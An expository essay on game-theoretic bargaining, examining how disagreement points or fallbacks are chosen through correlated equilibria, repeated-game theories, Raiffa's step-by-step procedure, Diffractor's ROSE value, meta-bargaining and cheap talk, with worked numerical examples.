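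Diffractor concedes this problem and asks whether there is a principled way to call one correlated equilibrium less fair than another. Press or Yield is symmetric, which suggests an equilibrium that gives each player 5.25. Most real disputes aren't symmetric, so the players have to choose an equilibrium some other way. They also need a way to produce the random draw, which is a separate difficulty without a mediator.

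A theorem of Aumann's gives some support for looking only at correlated equilibria. If all the players maximise their expected payoffs, know this about each other, and have the same prior beliefs, their play will follow a correlated equilibrium even if nobody operates a device, though the theorem doesn't determine which one. Shared prior beliefs are also a doubtful assumption here, because players who each expect the other to yield can both rationally press.

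### The objection from updateless decision theory

The commenter who disagreed with Diffractor and defended threats was drawing on updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should follow the policy that is best as judged before it learns how events turn out. Such an agent wouldn't drop a threat just because it regretted making it after the talks failed, so it could have a harsh fallback that it would actually carry out.

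In Treutlein's two-player game from the previous section, player 2's threat of $a_3$ moved the settlement from (4,4) to (2.5, 4.75). By making the threat, player 2 gains 0.75 when the talks succeed and loses 1 when they fail. If player 1 gives in to the threat, player 2 does better with a policy of threatening as long as the chance of breakdown is below about 43%. So far the commenter is right, and regret after a failure doesn't show that the policy was a mistake.

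But player 1 can choose a policy too. Suppose it can refuse every settlement that gives it less than 4. Leaving accidental breakdowns aside, the two policies lead to these payoffs:

| | Player 2 makes no threat | Player 2 threatens $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 would give in** | 4, 4 | 2.5, 4.75 |
| **Player 1 would refuse** | 4, 4 | −3, 2 |

There are two equilibria in pure policies. In one, player 2 threatens and player 1 gives in. In the other, player 1 would refuse, so player 2 makes no threat. The second is fragile if neither player sees the other's policy before choosing, because giving in is better for player 1 if there is any chance of a threat. But if player 2 sees player 1's policy before choosing its own, refusing is better for player 1. If player 1 sees player 2's policy first, player 2 should threaten.

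*An extension of Aumann's approach for reducing game theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar pattern in Chicken. In the post's formal model, updateless agents can exploit agents with more conventional decision theories, if the updateless agents' policies are visible in the right way. When two updateless agents meet, many outcomes remain possible, so they still have to coordinate, now on policies. The objection therefore defeats the claim that a serious fallback must be an equilibrium of the game after breakdown, but it doesn't establish that the threat point is the right fallback.

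The commenter also notes that an equilibrium fallback rewards players for changing their own preferences before the talks. In the same game, suppose player 2 raised its value for the outcome of $b_2$ and $a_3$ from 2 to slightly more than 3. Player 2's best reply would then be $a_3$, the equilibrium payoffs would be about (−3,3), and the settlement would move from (4,4) to (2,5). The commenter gives this objection little weight, because players may also have reasons to misrepresent their preferences under other bargaining schemes.

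The commenter also suggests using whatever really happens when bargaining fails. This is sensible, but parties who always reach agreement never find out what that is. They would need to look at other negotiations that failed, or have a theory of how they themselves would behave.

### A theory of disagreement for continuing relationships

Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, develop a theory of fallbacks that two players who meet repeatedly would actually carry out. In each period, the players first bargain over how to behave from then on, then can pay each other, and finally play a game such as Press or Yield. No court enforces anything, so an agreement holds only if both players have reason to keep it.

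In the version that Miller and Watson (2023) set out in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, one player, picked at random, makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. Three axioms give their words meaning:

- **No-fault disagreement.** If the responder rejects the offer, what the players do next can't depend on who made the offer, what it was, or whether anyone made a payment in that period. It can depend on what they did in earlier periods.
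- **Internal agreement consistency.** If the players accept an offer whose payoffs their current plan already provides in some other situation, after any payment between them, they carry it out.
- **Pareto external agreement consistency.** They also carry out an accepted offer whose payoffs come from one of the best plans that satisfy the first two axioms.

Without the first axiom, the players could agree to punish anyone who made an unwelcome proposal and to reward the other for turning it down. Miller and Watson show that every equilibrium payoff of the original game would then remain possible, even if players honoured every agreement that could sustain itself. With all three axioms, each player gets its fallback plus a share of the gains equal to its chance of making the offer, and the players' total payoff is unique.

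Press or Yield shows how this works. Both players yielding gives the highest total, 12, but each is tempted to press. Suppose each is equally likely to make the offer. The *Supplement to “A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Bargaining”* (Miller and Watson, 2013) gives a recipe that fits this game, using two fallbacks:

1. At any time, the current fallback is either (7,2) or (2,7). Both are Nash equilibria, so the players would carry out either one. If the talks fail, the same fallback applies again in the next period.
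2. If the talks succeed, both players yield and one pays the other. Starting from (7,2), they gain 3 by agreeing and split it equally, so their average payoffs per period are 8.5 and 3.5. Starting from (2,7), these are reversed.
3. If both keep the agreement, a fair coin chooses the next fallback, and each expects 6 per period from then on.
4. If one player presses after agreeing to yield, the next fallback is the one that favours the other player.

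A player who breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately, but its expected average payoff from the next period on falls from 6 to 3.5. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the player gives each period at least 2/7 as much weight as the one before, so even fairly impatient players can cooperate.

The fallback produces 9 instead of 12, and in this example it has to be inefficient. If the players always yielded after a breakdown, the fallback would be (6,6) regardless of their past conduct, and they would have no way to punish someone who pressed. A fallback of (7,2) in every period would fail for the same reason, because player 1 could press today and still bargain for 8.5 tomorrow. Miller and Watson find more generally that the best play under agreement usually requires wasteful play under disagreement. The two rival fallbacks that made agreement difficult in the one-shot game are useful here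 because the players can switch between them.

An employer and a worker face the same problem in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, an earlier draft by Miller and Watson. Suppose effort costs the worker 2 and is worth 6 to the employer. If the worker has kept past agreements, a breakdown in bargaining means no work and no pay for that period. With equal bargaining power, the worker can then negotiate a wage of 4, which leaves each side with 2. If the worker has shirked, the worker must work unpaid for a while after a breakdown, and refusing only prolongs the penalty. The worker's expected payoff is then 0.

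The worker has a reason to work because they are treated differently after shirking. If every breakdown led to no work and no pay, a worker could shirk and still negotiate a wage of 4 the next day. Bargaining power matters too, because a worker with none would get 0 either way. In the 2023 model, where the worker can vary the amount of effort, Miller and Watson find that the most effort the pair can sustain is proportional to the worker's bargaining power. When the two sides have equal power and no outside income, that maximum is half of what the standard theory allows.

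One reason for caution is that people often do retaliate against insulting offers, which the no-fault axiom forbids. Miller and Watson cite a model by Safronov and Strulovici that permits such retaliation and typically allows both efficient and inefficient outcomes. Another is that the theory doesn't explain the first fallback. Later fallbacks come from the players' most recent agreement, but if they have never agreed on anything, Miller and Watson say the fallback must come from outside the relationship, perhaps from a social norm. In the Press or Yield example, starting with (7,2) rather than (2,7) changes each player's payoff by 5 per period. The players have an ongoing way to manage their fallbacks only after the first one is settled.

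### Playing a game between offers

In Busch and Wen's model, players can sign a binding contract but must play a disagreement game after every rejected offer. They work out exactly how much the settlement can vary. In earlier wage bargaining models with a similar structure, a union that rejected an offer could either strike or keep working at the old wage.

The answer depends on how well a player can do after rejecting an offer, once it has compensated the other for cooperating. Measure all payoffs from each player's minmax value. For player 2, the relevant number is

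$$w_2 = \max_a \bigl[\,u_2(a) - g_1(a)\,\bigr]$$

where $a$ is a pair of actions in the disagreement game, $u_2(a)$ is player 2's payoff, and $g_1(a)$ is what player 1 could gain by deviating. If the contract is worth $S$ on the same scale, a very patient player 1 can end up with as little as $(S - w_2)/2$ above its minmax value.

Suppose the disagreement game is Press or Yield and the contract is worth 14 per period. Each player's minmax value is 2, so $S = 10$. When player 1 yields and player 2 presses, player 2 gets 5 above its minmax value and player 1 can't gain by deviating, so $w_2 = 5$. Player 1's worst settlement is therefore $2 + (10-5)/2 = 4.5$, and by symmetry its best is 9.5. Correlated equilibrium left the same range open, so repeated bargaining hasn't narrowed it.

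The players now have more ways to waste the surplus. If they are patient enough, any feasible pair of payoffs above 4.5 each is an equilibrium outcome. For example, they might both yield forever and never sign the contract, getting 6 each when they could have had 7. In this equilibrium, every proposer demands everything and every responder refuses. Anyone who makes a reasonable offer triggers a switch to the equilibrium that is worst for that player. Miller and Watson's no-fault axiom rules out this kind of response to an offer.

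Busch and Wen also show that the ambiguity would disappear if the players were committed to a fixed schedule of actions after rejections, and agreement always gave them at least as much in total as disagreement. There would then be only one equilibrium division and no need for delay. The schedule would not have to be fair or efficient. But different schedules lead to different divisions, so the players would have the same conflict over which schedule to adopt.

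### When a unique equilibrium is still a bad fallback

Even a game with only one Nash equilibrium may not avoid these problems if it has three or more players, because two of them may be able to do better by making a deal that excludes the third.

Treutlein gives an example in which each player picks one of three options. Each player's payoff is the sum of the contributions from the three players' choices. The entries below list each option's contributions to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

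| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's choice** | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Player 2's choice** | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Player 3's choice** | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Option 1 is best for each player whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium pays (5,5,15). All three players do better if players 1 and 2 switch to option 3, which changes the payoffs to (6,6,17). These payoffs are also the Nash bargaining solution when (5,5,15) is the fallback.

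But if players 1 and 2 both choose option 2, they get 8 each without any help from player 3, whose payoff falls to 5. They therefore have no reason to accept 6. Player 3 cannot win them over with a more generous split either, because any outcome that gives player 3 at least its fallback of 15 leaves players 1 and 2 with at most about 12.7 between them, less than the 16 they can get on their own. Even if the players could pay each other, the three of them can produce only 29 in total, less than the 31 needed to give player 3 its 15 and the other two their 16.

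An outcome is coalitionally stable if no group of players can leave the agreement and make all its members better off. In this game, no stable outcome gives every player at least its Nash equilibrium payoff. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the fallback, even though it is unique and no player could gain by deviating alone.

Treutlein proposes a different fallback, also without threats. Each player gets the best payoff it can guarantee itself when the others may form any groups they like and choose whichever efficient plan for their group is worst for that player. Here this gives (5,5,5), because players 1 and 2 might choose option 2. This fallback doesn't make the bargaining solution stable in this example, although Treutlein suggests that such a fallback would. In the Nash solution from (5,5,5), players 1 and 2 divide their time equally between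 options 2 and 3, which pays (7,7,11). Players 1 and 2 would still rather leave and get 8 each.

A stable outcome exists if player 3 can count on only 5 when the others exclude it. Players 1 and 2 choose option 2, and the payoffs are (8,8,5). With that as the fallback, nobody would leave. But without side payments there would be nothing left to bargain over, since players 1 and 2 already have the highest total they can reach.

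Diffractor runs into the same difficulty when extending equilibrium fallbacks beyond two players. What a group would get without an agreement depends on whether the outsiders act as a single team or as separate individuals. Player 3's fallback, for example, is either 5 or 15, depending on whether players 1 and 2 have already made a deal with each other.

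## Theory: bargaining over the fallback first

When a game has many possible fallbacks, like the correlated equilibria of Press or Yield, the players could negotiate over the fallback before they negotiate over the contract. But those earlier talks might fail too, so the players need a fallback for them. If they disagree about that one, they need still earlier talks, and so on without end.

### When the regress does harm

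The regress stops if the players agree at some level about what failure would bring. Suppose the contract talks in Press or Yield have a 10% risk of breakdown, and the players first discuss whether the fallback should be (7,2), (2,7) or a lottery between them. Suppose they also accept that if they can't agree on a fallback, both would press after a breakdown. Each then expects 6.3 if the talks about the fallback fail. Player 1 would like (7,2), which is worth 9.25 to it overall, but player 2 would refuse because it would get only 4.25. The lotteries that both players accept give player 1 between 6.3 and 7.2, so the players are left arguing over 0.9 units instead of 5.

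But if player 1 expects (7,2) anyway, it has no reason to discuss a lottery. The players then disagree about the second-level default for the same reason they disagreed about the first, and adding a third level would not obviously help.

Interim agreements can also do harm if the parties' preferences change. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016) analyses negotiations in which each agreement becomes the status quo for the next. The players disagree more often than they would if the status quo were set independently of their agreements, and under some conditions they reach complete gridlock. A legislator might oppose a spending increase that everyone wants this year because they fear being unable to reverse it later.

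### Raiffa's step-by-step procedure

With fixed preferences, interim agreements can work well. In the early 1950s Howard Raiffa proposed a procedure that raises the default in steps, which Trockel (2009), in *An Exact Non-cooperative Support for the Sequential Raiffa Solution*, writes as a recursion. Let $f_1(d_2)$ be the most that player 1 can get while player 2 still gets its default payoff $d_2$, and define $f_2(d_1)$ in the same way. The next default is the midpoint between the two players' best outcomes:

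$$d^{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(f_1(d_2),\, d_2) + (d_1,\, f_2(d_1))\bigr]$$

For example, suppose the frontier is the quarter circle $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = 1$ and the players start from (0,0).

| Round | Best for player 1 | Best for player 2 | New default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.866, 0.500 | 0.500, 0.866 | 0.683, 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.730, 0.683 | 0.683, 0.730 | 0.707, 0.707 |

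After three rounds each player has 0.7067, and the limit is 0.7071. The procedure converges quickly on any convex feasible set. Each round gives each player half of the most they could still gain, and the rise in the other player's default can only reduce what remains. The amount still in dispute therefore shrinks by at least half each round.

The players don't have to go through all the rounds. Trockel quotes a game by the economist Roger Myerson in which a fair coin decides who makes an offer in each of a fixed number of rounds. If the players reject every offer, they get their disagreement payoffs. In the last round, the proposer can take everything above the other's default, so each player expects 0.5 before the coin toss. In the round before, neither player will accept less than 0.5, so the proposer can keep only 0.866. In a three-round game, the first proposer offers 0.683 and keeps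 0.730, and the other accepts immediately. The rising defaults are what each player expects from the remaining rounds, so a court has to enforce only the accepted offer. The players also have to believe that the deadline is final.

Trockel changes the game so that the players agree on exactly the Raiffa solution. The player who receives the opening offer can accept it or choose how many rounds of Myerson's game to play instead. With enough rounds, that player can expect a payoff as close as they like to what the Raiffa solution gives them, so they have reason to reject any offer that gives them less.

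None of this explains where the first default comes from. If the players start from (0.6, 0) on the same quarter circle, the new defaults are (0.8, 0.4), (0.858, 0.5) and (0.862, 0.507), and player 1 keeps most of its initial advantage. The 14-unit contract in Press or Yield has a straight frontier, so Raiffa's procedure finishes in one round. From (7, 2), the players' best outcomes are (12, 2) and (7, 7), and their midpoint, (9.5, 4.5), is the same settlement as before. A player who objected to (7, 2) as the fallback therefore has as much reason to object to it as the starting point.

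A related scheme for groups, called sequential deliberation, leaves the starting point open too. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) describes a process in which two randomly chosen members bargain in each round, and their agreement becomes the default for the next pair. The analysis assumes that each pair reaches the Nash solution. Unlike in the two-player case, the default need not rise for everyone, because members outside the pair may lose from a round's result.

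### Tossing a coin to decide who decides

Two parties who can't agree on any fallback might let chance decide. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, supposes that if talks fail, a fair coin picks one player to be a "random dictator". The dictator can choose any feasible outcome, as long as it doesn't hurt the other player for no benefit to itself. On the quarter circle the dictator would choose (1,0) or (0,1), so each player expects 0.5 if talks fail and will accept no less in a deal.

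Soileau then deletes every outcome that gives either player less than this, applies the same coin toss to the remaining outcomes, and repeats. Each round at least halves the width and height of the smallest box containing the remaining outcomes, so the set shrinks to a single point. On the quarter circle, the steps are the same as Raiffa's starting from (0,0).

The deletions are questionable after the first round. Soileau justifies them with Nash's axiom that removing unchosen outcomes doesn't change the solution, but Nash held the disagreement point fixed. Here, removing outcomes also weakens the threat, because the winner of the toss, who could have chosen (1,0), is now limited to (0.866, 0.5). If the talks failed, the winner would have no reason to respect that limit unless the players had already agreed to it.

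Diffractor points out that using a random dictator as the default gives the players no incentive to lie about their favourite outcomes, since they would want those carried out if they won. A random dictator could also replace the disputed fallback in Press or Yield. Whoever won the coin toss would take all 14 units, so each player would get 7 on average.

But the coin toss avoids the old dispute only if the players give up their right to walk away. Salamanca, an economist at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, builds a bargaining solution on a dictator who must leave the others willing to participate. If the players' fallback is (7,2), such a dictator could take 12 as player 1 but only 7 as player 2, so player 1 again expects 9.5. A player 1 who expects a fallback of (7,2) would not give up the right to walk away.

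Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, start from a more general rule that assigns a disagreement point to every set of feasible outcomes. Soileau's coin toss is one such rule. Given the rule and a weak rationality axiom, they find a unique agreement for any number of players, which they interpret as the limit of a series of partial agreements. So before a step-by-step process can settle everything, the parties need the same view of how a conflict would end, both at the start and for every smaller dispute along the way.

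### The ROSE value

Diffractor's own proposal combines a random order of play with an attempt to make threats less profitable than they are under the coco value. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. One player leads by choosing an action, or a random mix of actions. It assumes the other will do whatever is best for itself, and offers to pay it just enough to maximise their total payoff instead.
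2. The other player then proposes the plan with the highest total of all, guarantees the leader what it would have got from step 1, and keeps the rest.
3. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

If player 1 leads, it gets

$$\max_{a_1}\Bigl[\max_{a_2}(u_1+u_2) - \max_{a_2} u_2\Bigr]$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the players' actions. The last term is what player 2 could get by ignoring the offer, which is the least it will accept.

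Suppose player 2 can choose A, worth \$10 to itself and nothing to player 1, or B, worth \$6 to itself and \$8 to player 1. Player 1 can only make payments. B gives the higher total, \$14, but player 2 could get \$10 from A. Player 1 therefore pays player 2 \$4 to choose B, so player 1 ends up with \$4 and player 2 with \$10. The result is the same if player 2 leads.

Now suppose player 1 has a button that costs it nothing to press and destroys \$1,000 of player 2's money whatever player 2 does. Pressing it lowers the best total and player 2's best payoff by the same amount, so the difference between those two amounts doesn't change and player 1 gains nothing. Under the coco value, the same harm was worth \$500 to player 1.

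Diffractor acknowledges that the ROSE value is less robust against conditional threats. Suppose player 1 can set a trap that destroys \$1,000 of player 2's money only if player 2 chooses A. Player 2's best alternative is now B without any payment. When player 1 leads, it gets \$8 and player 2 gets \$6. When player 2 leads, player 1 still gets \$4 and player 2 still gets \$10. The trap therefore raises player 1's average from \$4 to \$6. A trap that destroyed only \$4 would work just as well, so player 1 at least gains nothing by making the threat larger than that.

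If the players can't pay each other, Diffractor uses an imaginary currency whose exchange rate is set by the slope of the frontier at the outcome under consideration. An outcome is a ROSE solution if using its exchange rate produces that same outcome, and there may be more than one such solution.

Suppose two players can choose (0, 6), (5, 5), (6, 0) or any lottery between them, and get (0, 0) if they fail to agree. At the outcome (3, 5.4), one unit of player 2's utility trades for five of player 1's. At that rate, player 1 could take 6 and leave player 2 with 4.8 when player 1 leads, and player 2 could take 6 and leave player 1 with nothing when player 2 leads. The average of these two results is (3, 5.4), so this outcome passes the test. But (5, 5) and (5.4, 3) also pass, and the players have to choose among the three.

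### Bargaining over the solutions

Diffractor suggests treating this choice as another bargaining game and applying ROSE again. Even the worst of the solutions gives a player at least as much as it would expect from a random dictator. The players can therefore promise each other that minimum before they argue about the rest, and the promise becomes the new disagreement point. If they set the minimum at each player's worst ROSE solution, the example develops like this:

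| Round | Each player's minimum at the start | ROSE solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (3, 5.4), (5, 5), (5.4, 3) |
| 2 | 3 | (4.2, 5.16), (5, 5), (5.16, 4.2) |
| 3 | 4.2 | (4.68, 5.06), (5, 5), (5.06, 4.68) |

The gap between a player's best and worst solutions shrinks by 60% each round, and all three solutions approach (5,5). Impatient players could stop after a few rounds without losing much.

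This is encouraging, but the example is small and symmetric. Diffractor has not proved that the method works in general, and is unsure what the disagreement points should be or how the method would extend to more than two players. The economist John Harsanyi had a similar idea for games in which a generalised version of the coco value gives several answers. He thought large groups might stay with one of them because the alternatives were too hard to compute.

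Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, study a similar procedure for two players who propose different bargaining solutions. Each stage improves the disagreement point, and the procedure converges to a point on the Pareto frontier.

A commenter on Diffractor's proposal objected that one obstinate player can still threaten to destroy everything, even if the amounts in dispute become tiny. Suppose that after two rounds each player has been promised 4.2. Player 1 now demands (5.16, 4.2) and says it will otherwise wreck the negotiation. Player 2 can safely refuse if the promise binds, because it still gets at least 4.2. Otherwise, refusing might leave it with nothing. Assuming a bluffing player 1 would settle for (5, 5), player 2 would then do better to give in if it thought the chance that player 1 was serious was above 16%.

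Diffractor replies that a failure in round three should lead to round three's disagreement point, which is already fairly good. This answers the objection only if something makes the players honour that point. In the example, the players might get 4.2 each in expectation from a lottery with an 84% chance of (5,5) and nothing otherwise. After a breakdown, they would have to hold this lottery even though (5,5), a better outcome, was still available.

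Diffractor also describes a way to avoid rewarding obstinacy, based on an idea from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If refusal leads to (0,0), player 2 could accept player 1's demand for 5.16 slightly less than 97% of the time. Player 1 would then average less than the 5 it would get from a fair offer. But this assumes that (5,5) is the fair outcome. A player 1 who sincerely thought (5.16, 4.2) was fair would regard player 2 as the obstinate one.

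There is some reason to think that raising a poor fallback needn't prevent a deal, even if it might make the parties less willing to compromise. Anbarci and Celik (2025), in *Ideal Default for Resolving Disputes Efficiently*, study arbitration where neither side knows the other's favourite outcome. They find that the best default maximises the combined payoffs that the hardest-to-persuade types of each party would get by staying out, so making the default unattractive is not the best way to get agreement. Unlike Diffractor's parties, though, theirs have an arbitration mechanism to join.

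### Disagreeing about which rule is fair

The parties could skip the rounds and use one rule to choose both the deal and the fallback. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) extends Nash's axioms to problems with no given fallback. The only rule that satisfies them chooses the deal and the fallback together to maximise the product of the players' gains from the fallback to the deal. A worse fallback makes those gains larger, so the rule favours bad fallbacks. If the players can divide up to 14 units, the rule selects 7 each as the deal and 0 each as the fallback.

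*Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2011) addresses the same problem by extending the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Both rules can be justified by reasonable axioms, so the parties could disagree about which to use.

Economists call this kind of disagreement meta-bargaining, and Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) credit Eric van Damme with the first model of it. In van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), each player chooses a bargaining solution and demands the payoff it would give them. If the demands are incompatible, the players delete every outcome that gives anyone more than they demanded, then apply their solutions to the remaining outcomes.

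Suppose the disagreement point is (0,0) and the Pareto frontier is the straight line from (6,12) to (12,0). The Nash solution is (6,12) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (8,8). Player 1 therefore backs Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 backs Nash.

| Round | Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 6.86 | 12 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 12 |
| Limit | 6 | 12 |

After the first round, the players delete all outcomes that give player 1 more than 8. This lowers player 1's largest possible gain, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives player 1 less. The Nash solution is still (6,12), so player 2 never has to lower its demand, and player 1 eventually has to accept the Nash solution.

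Van Damme requires the solutions to satisfy all of Nash's axioms except the one about deleting outcomes. They must also be risk-sensitive, meaning roughly that a player does no worse when the opponent becomes more risk-averse. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that, of the solutions meeting these conditions, only Nash's is an equilibrium in every bargaining game.

This result depends on how the players combine their demands, which makes it less decisive. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) shows that van Damme's mechanism can produce inefficient outcomes, although a modified version avoids this and leads to the same conclusion. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, also supports Nash's solution, using a game that allows any bargaining solution and any number of players.

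But the economist Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's mechanism so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is optimal, as *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) recounts. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's mechanism, and in that version only the egalitarian solution, which gives both players equal gains, is an equilibrium in every game.

In the example, if both players backed Nash's solution under van Damme's mechanism, player 1 would get 6 and player 2 would get 12. If both backed the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution under Chun's mechanism, each would get 8. The players would therefore disagree about the mechanism too. They would argue about this only after accepting (0,0) as the disagreement point.

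## Theory: what talk can settle without a mediator

The step-by-step procedures for choosing a fallback need something to make the players keep the promises they make along the way. Without it, the players can only talk. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, define cheap talk as plain conversation that goes through no mediator, binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. Such talk can still change what each player expects the other to do, and in Press or Yield those expectations determine the fallback.

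### Why players can always ignore talk

Adding talk to a game never removes an equilibrium. If player 2 ignores whatever player 1 says, player 1 may as well speak at random. If player 1 speaks at random, player 2 is right to ignore it. This is called a babbling equilibrium. Afterwards the players can play any equilibrium of the original game, so all three equilibria of Press or Yield survive, however long the players talk.

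Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept the logic but think it poorly predicts how people who share a language behave. In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and can choose among three equally good restaurants. If Susan says she is going to the second one, Roberto could treat this as noise, but Farrell and Rabin say that people who reason this way tend to eat alone.

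Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about the speaker's own plans. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed the statement. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. Susan's statement passes both tests.

Statements in Press or Yield do less well. A proposal that both players yield isn't self-committing, because a player who expects the other to yield would rather press. Player 1's statement "I will press" is self-committing, because player 2 will yield if it believes the statement, and pressing is then player 1's best reply. But the statement isn't self-signalling, because player 1 wants player 2 to yield whatever player 1 plans to do, and would say the same thing even if it meant to yield.

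Robert Aumann raised this objection about a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together and concluded that such statements should persuade nobody. Farrell and Rabin find this objection reasonable but suspect that talk would help the hunters anyway. That is plausible for the hunters, who both prefer the outcome under discussion, but player 2 in Press or Yield has more reason to be suspicious.

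Talk may settle the fallback if only one player can speak. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes a model by Joseph Farrell in which listeners believe a suggestion whenever following it would be rational for everyone. The speaker then gets the highest payoff consistent with both players being rational, if some equilibrium gives it that much. In Press or Yield this payoff is 7, so the speaker would get its preferred fallback, and the players would have to agree on who speaks.

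### What long conversations guarantee

When both players can speak, the main theoretical result comes from Rabin (1994), *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*. Rabin proves that if the players are in equilibrium and communicate for a long time, each gets at least the payoff from the Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player. Farrell and Rabin explain informally that the worst a player can do is give up and tell the other to choose. Rabin also rejects the strong versions of two common beliefs about talk before a game: that it leads players to a Nash equilibrium, and that, if they do play an equilibrium, it leads them to a Pareto-efficient one.

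Babbling is always possible, so this can't be true of every equilibrium in the ordinary sense. Farrell and Rabin therefore restate the theorem for "plausible" equilibria, and Crawford notes that Rabin's approach restricts what players may believe. In effect, a player who says "you choose" must be able to count on the other to understand and act on it.

An earlier model by Farrell, which Crawford also describes, shows where the floor comes from. Two people, Pat and Chris, want to spend the evening together. Pat prefers the opera and Chris a prize fight. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at their own favourite event, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they go to different places. Without talk, both randomise in the symmetric equilibrium, and each expects only 2/3.

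Now let them announce their plans simultaneously, possibly several times. They carry out the first pair of announcements that match and ignore any that don't. If they never match, they go back to randomising. In each round, a person can insist on their own favourite or concede. If $v$ is what each expects when a round fails, the probability of insisting that makes the other willing to do either is

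$$p = \frac{2 - v}{3 - 2v}$$

With one round, $v$ is 2/3 and $p$ is 0.8. The payoffs for longer conversations follow by working backwards.

| Rounds of talk | Chance that each insists in the first round | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.667 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.933 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.996 |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 1 |

Talk helps, but each person insists more stubbornly when more rounds remain, and the expected payoff never rises above 1, which is what each would get by letting the other choose. If they could always coordinate and took turns getting their way, they would average 1.5.

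In Press or Yield, Rabin's floor is 2. This rules out a fallback in which both players are sure to press, but the theorem guarantees very little here, because a player can secure 2 without any talk by always yielding. The possible settlements still range from (7,2) to (2,7).

Farrell's procedure does even less in this game. Without talk, each player expects 4.67 from randomising, which is better than the 2 it would get by conceding. A player who announces "press" gets 7 if the other announces "yield" and 4.67 if the other also announces "press". A player who announces "yield" gets at most 4.67. Both therefore announce "press" in every round and never agree. The contract makes conceding even less attractive, because at a 10% risk of breakdown it would leave a player with 4.25 instead of 6.77.

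*Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* (Jamison, 2012) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from different assumptions. In Jamison's model, an announcement counts only if it is close to a best reply to what the other player is expected to do or has been saying. If the conversation converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, and players who talk optimally reach an efficient one. Jamison avoids babbling by assuming that players cannot ignore useful statements. But any efficient equilibrium can result, so (7,2) and (2,7) both remain possible. Narrowing the choice would require a theory of which equilibria stand out, a subject that *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* takes up.

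All these models assume quite sophisticated players. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, instead assume that people reason only a few steps ahead and tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. The simplest reasoner expects the other player to act at random. In Press or Yield, such a player yields, because yielding gives 4 on average and pressing gives 3.5. Two such players get 6 each without talking. If one of them can speak first, it honestly says that it will yield, the other believes it and presses, and their average payoff falls to 4.5. Players who reason one step further would both press without talking and get nothing, so an announcement raises their average payoff from 0 to 4.5.

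Talk can lower payoffs as well as raise them, as Ellingsen and Östling find for some games of this type. Crawford's *Let's talk it over* (2017) re-examines Farrell's and Rabin's models in a similar way. It partly supports their assumptions about how players use language, but suggests that the resulting "agreements" are not a full meeting of minds.

### Tossing a coin without an outsider

Two players who can't persuade each other could leave the choice to chance without a mediator. Each names 0 or 1 at the same moment. If the numbers match, player 1 will press and player 2 will yield after a breakdown. If they differ, the roles are reversed. Farrell and Rabin mention a version in which the players say "odd" or "even".

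This is a jointly controlled lottery, in which neither player can change the odds alone. If player 2 picks at random, the two choices match half the time, whatever player 1 names. Player 1 wants a match and player 2 wants a mismatch, so each has a reason to be unpredictable. Once they know the result, neither player gains by departing from it if they expect the other to comply, because (7,2) and (2,7) are both equilibria.

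The players must name their numbers simultaneously. If player 2 heard player 1's number first, it would always name the other one and win. They could prevent this by sealing their written numbers in envelopes before opening either. They can also produce other odds. For example, if each names a digit from 0 to 9, player 1 could win when the last digit of the sum is 0 to 6, which gives it a 70% chance. They would then have to agree on the odds.

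If a fair coin toss decides who presses and who yields, each player expects a fallback payoff of 4.5. This is slightly less than the 4.67 from the mixed equilibrium, in which nobody talks and each player presses one time in three. The coin toss rules out both players pressing, the worst outcome, but also both yielding, the best one. In the mixed equilibrium both yield 4/9 of the time, which more than makes up for the 1/9 chance that both press.

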